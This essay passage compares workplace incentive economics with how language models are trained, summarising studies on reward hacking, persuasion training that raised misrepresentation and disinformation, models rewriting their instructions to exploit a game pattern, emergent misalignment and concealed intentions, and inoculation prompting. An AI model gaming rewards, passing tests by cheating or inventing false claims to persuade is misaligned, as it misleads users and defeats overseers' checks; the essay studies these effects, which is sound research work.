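About half of the rise in output at Safelite came from a change in which installers worked there, rather than from individual installers working faster. Best-of-n sampling works entirely by this kind of selection, choosing among a model's outputs without changing the model.

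The installers did much of this sorting themselves, using what they knew about their own speed. Answers can't sort themselves, so selection in best-of-n depends entirely on the proxy. A company that hired people based only on a typing test would be closer to best-of-n than Safelite was.

Selection can also only choose among answers the policy already produces. Suppose one in 1,000 of a policy's answers uses a trick that the proxy overrates. The chance that 64 draws include at least one such answer is 1 − 0.999⁶⁴, or about 6%, so best-of-64 would rarely find it. In a reinforcement learning run with 307,000 scored answers, the trick would appear about 300 times even if it never became more common. Each appearance can lead training to make the trick slightly more likely, so it can become routine.

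Company records often mix the selection of workers with changes in their behaviour. A developer can study the two effects separately by running best-of-n, which selects among a model's outputs, and reinforcement learning, which changes the model, on the same starting model. Wang and colleagues found that formatting brought unearned reward under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n.

### Relative pay without co-workers

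A small example shows how closely Wang and colleagues' training algorithm resembles linear relative pay. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same prompt, which score 2, 3, 3 and 4. The table shows how far each score is above or below the mean of the other three. In the last column, answer C gets 2 extra points because the proxy rewards its length.

| Answer | Score | Compared with the others | After adding 5 to every score | After adding 2 to C only |
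|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1.33 | −1.33 | −2.00 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.67 |
| C (long) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| D | 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |

Relative scoring removes errors that all the answers share, but not errors that favour some of them. An easy prompt that adds 5 points to all four scores gives no answer an advantage, just as relative pay kept fruit pickers from losing out when the field was poor. The extra 2 points for length don't cancel, because only C gets them. They move C from the middle to first place, and the best answer, D, gets half as much encouragement as before.

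Fruit pickers whose pay depended on how their output compared with their co-workers' held back when working near friends, since picking faster would have lowered their friends' pay. A model trained by scoring its answers against each other doesn't have this reason to hold back. It writes each answer without seeing the others, and nobody is hurt when one scores lower than the rest.

Training on scores relative to other answers, rather than on the scores themselves, reduces noise without changing what the policy learns on average. The mean score of the other answers doesn't depend on the answer being scored, so subtracting it lowers the score of every possible answer by the same amount. Because probabilities must add up to 1, the effects of these equal reductions cancel out.

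In theory, self-interested fruit pickers would have worked almost as hard under relative pay as on a piece rate. The real pickers didn't, but a trained model can't depart from the theory as they did. This claim about models comes from algebra, not from an experiment, and it doesn't hold exactly for algorithms that divide by the spread of the scores.

### Training to win customers and votes

Some training is more like a tournament. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two open 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote two messages at a time. Twenty customers, voters or readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini chose between them, and the model then learned to imitate the winner. In a second version, it also learned to predict what the audience said about the messages.

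The audience saw only the messages, so it could penalize a false claim only if it sounded false. One model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, a model raised the death toll from 78 to 80. The models made these claims even though their prompts included instructions to be truthful.

The table gives the results of the second version. The win rates are against the same model before training, and GPT-4o counted the problems.

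| Task | Model | Win rate | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

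El and Zou also counted populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Misconduct rose in nine of the ten cases. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell even though the posts gained more readers.

The paper's abstract reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. About four more of Qwen's sales pitches contained misrepresentation.

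The sales result for Qwen is also hard to explain as a tradeoff between honesty and success, because training hardly improved its win rate, yet misrepresentation rose by about 40%. Perhaps any training on its own sales pitches would have made the model less accurate. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches, with no audience, would help test this.

The gain in persuasion, at least, appeared with people as well as simulated customers. When people compared sales pitches Llama wrote before and after training, they chose the post-training pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

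El and Zou did not compare their models with human sellers. A person paid by commission has the same reason to exaggerate, and callers on relative pay cheated in the experiment by Flory and colleagues. But a human seller also has to think about returned goods, her reputation and the law, none of which entered the models' training. These concerns might restrain people more than models, but this is a guess, because a developer could add a penalty for returned goods to the reward.

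### Effort for a teammate

Models do take some account of payoffs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) made the payoffs part of a problem that models had to reason about. Each model handled a case in which one option was unsafe, and only its partner could find out which. The partner had to give something up to find out, and doing so mainly helped somebody else.

In one version, a model can do its own work for 0.35 points or pay a cost k to help its partner. Success is worth 1 point to the pair, and the model gets a share α of it. Helping pays off for the model itself only if

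$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

If k is 0.10 and the model's share is 40%, the model gains 0.40 by helping but loses 0.45. Its partner gains 0.60, so the pair would be better off if the model helped.

GPT-5.6 Sol always helped when helping was slightly profitable and never when it was slightly unprofitable. Claude Opus 4.8 helped in 46% of the cases where helping lowered its payoff, and Claude Fable 5 in 98%. Both Claude models correctly answered every question about which choice had the higher payoff, so they weren't confused about the arithmetic.

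There is not enough evidence to call Fable 5 generous. When it had to play the whole game, including passing on the warning and acting on it, it helped in only 56% of cases when helping was free and 6% when helping cost 0.15. The pair never succeeded, and the model's answers often broke the required format. Whether it helped evidently depended on how the game presented the choice, so its behavior in one version doesn't reliably predict how it would treat a teammate elsewhere.

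Malenfant then had the models rewrite their own instructions to raise the team's score. With Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, the success rate rose from 22% to 100%, which on its own would have suggested excellent teamwork, but help fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option in the game always being the unsafe one. The success rate dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant broke this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

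No people played this game. A human teammate who made a sacrifice to help might expect thanks or a later favour, as the fruit pickers probably did, but these models had no further rounds in which to return favours.

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economics of hidden effort also applies to teams of language models. In its example, a mine owner can't see how hard a miner works, and offering him $100 for a gold find raises expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. Monitoring should carry over to models fairly well. Bonuses are more doubtful, because Zhou and Ackerman's models didn't work any better for outcomes they preferred. A payment that isn't part of a model's training or its stated objective may have no effect.

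### Permission, names and fines

Cheating that a model learns in training can spread to other tasks. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* reported that models which had learned to cheat on coding tasks of the kind Anthropic uses in its own training also misbehaved on unrelated tasks. The misconduct spread less when the training prompt permitted the cheating. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking cites other evidence of such spread, including models that conceal their intentions.

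A likely reason is that the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour, so a change that helps it cheat at coding can also affect its behaviour on other tasks. Dishonesty may or may not spread in the same way in workers. Jacob and Levitt's study of altered answer sheets, for instance, doesn't show whether the teachers who altered them also cheated in other parts of their lives.

Researchers call the permissive wording *inoculation prompting*. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes an experiment in which every program in the training data was a cheat that passed only the one test in the prompt. During training, the researchers asked for such programs in the prompt. They then removed the request and checked whether the model still cheated. With two of the four wordings they tried, the model did better than it had before training. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less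 well, so an arbitrary change to the prompt isn't enough.

In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a sentence in the training prompt told two models how to make a test pass without solving the problem. The models did this almost every time, but almost never after the researchers removed the sentence. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a model learns to associate cheating with prompts that permit it, so it rarely cheats on ordinary prompts, which don't.

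A model trained with permission to cheat may still cheat later if a prompt resembles that permission. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until a similar prompt triggers it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) uses wordings that range from a request to cheat at every opportunity to a statement that only dangerously misaligned AIs would cheat.

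In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, people did less harm when the instructions called it sabotage. That effect appeared while the wording was in place, whereas inoculation prompting changes how a model behaves after the prompt's wording is removed.

The closer comparison is with warnings given to an already trained model, and the results there are mixed. Asking o3 not to cheat made no difference in METR's trial, while some strict prompts worked well on GPT-5. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, and judges classed 57% of final solutions as reward hacking. Prompts that stressed valid results didn't reliably lower that rate. People may respond more consistently to being told that something is wrong, but one laboratory experiment is weak evidence for this.

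In "A fine is a price" (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied day-care centres in Israel that began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and lateness stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. As the title suggests, parents may have begun to treat lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff.

The parents kept coming late after the fine ended, whereas the models nearly stopped cheating once the permission ended, so the fine is an imperfect analogy for the permission in the training prompt. The parents may have lost a sense of obligation, or learned that nothing worse would happen to them. Neither explanation has an obvious counterpart in a model whose training linked cheating to a particular sentence. A better human comparison, which none of these studies of people made, would permit one group of workers to cheat on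 a paid task and forbid another, then withdraw the permission and give both groups a different job.
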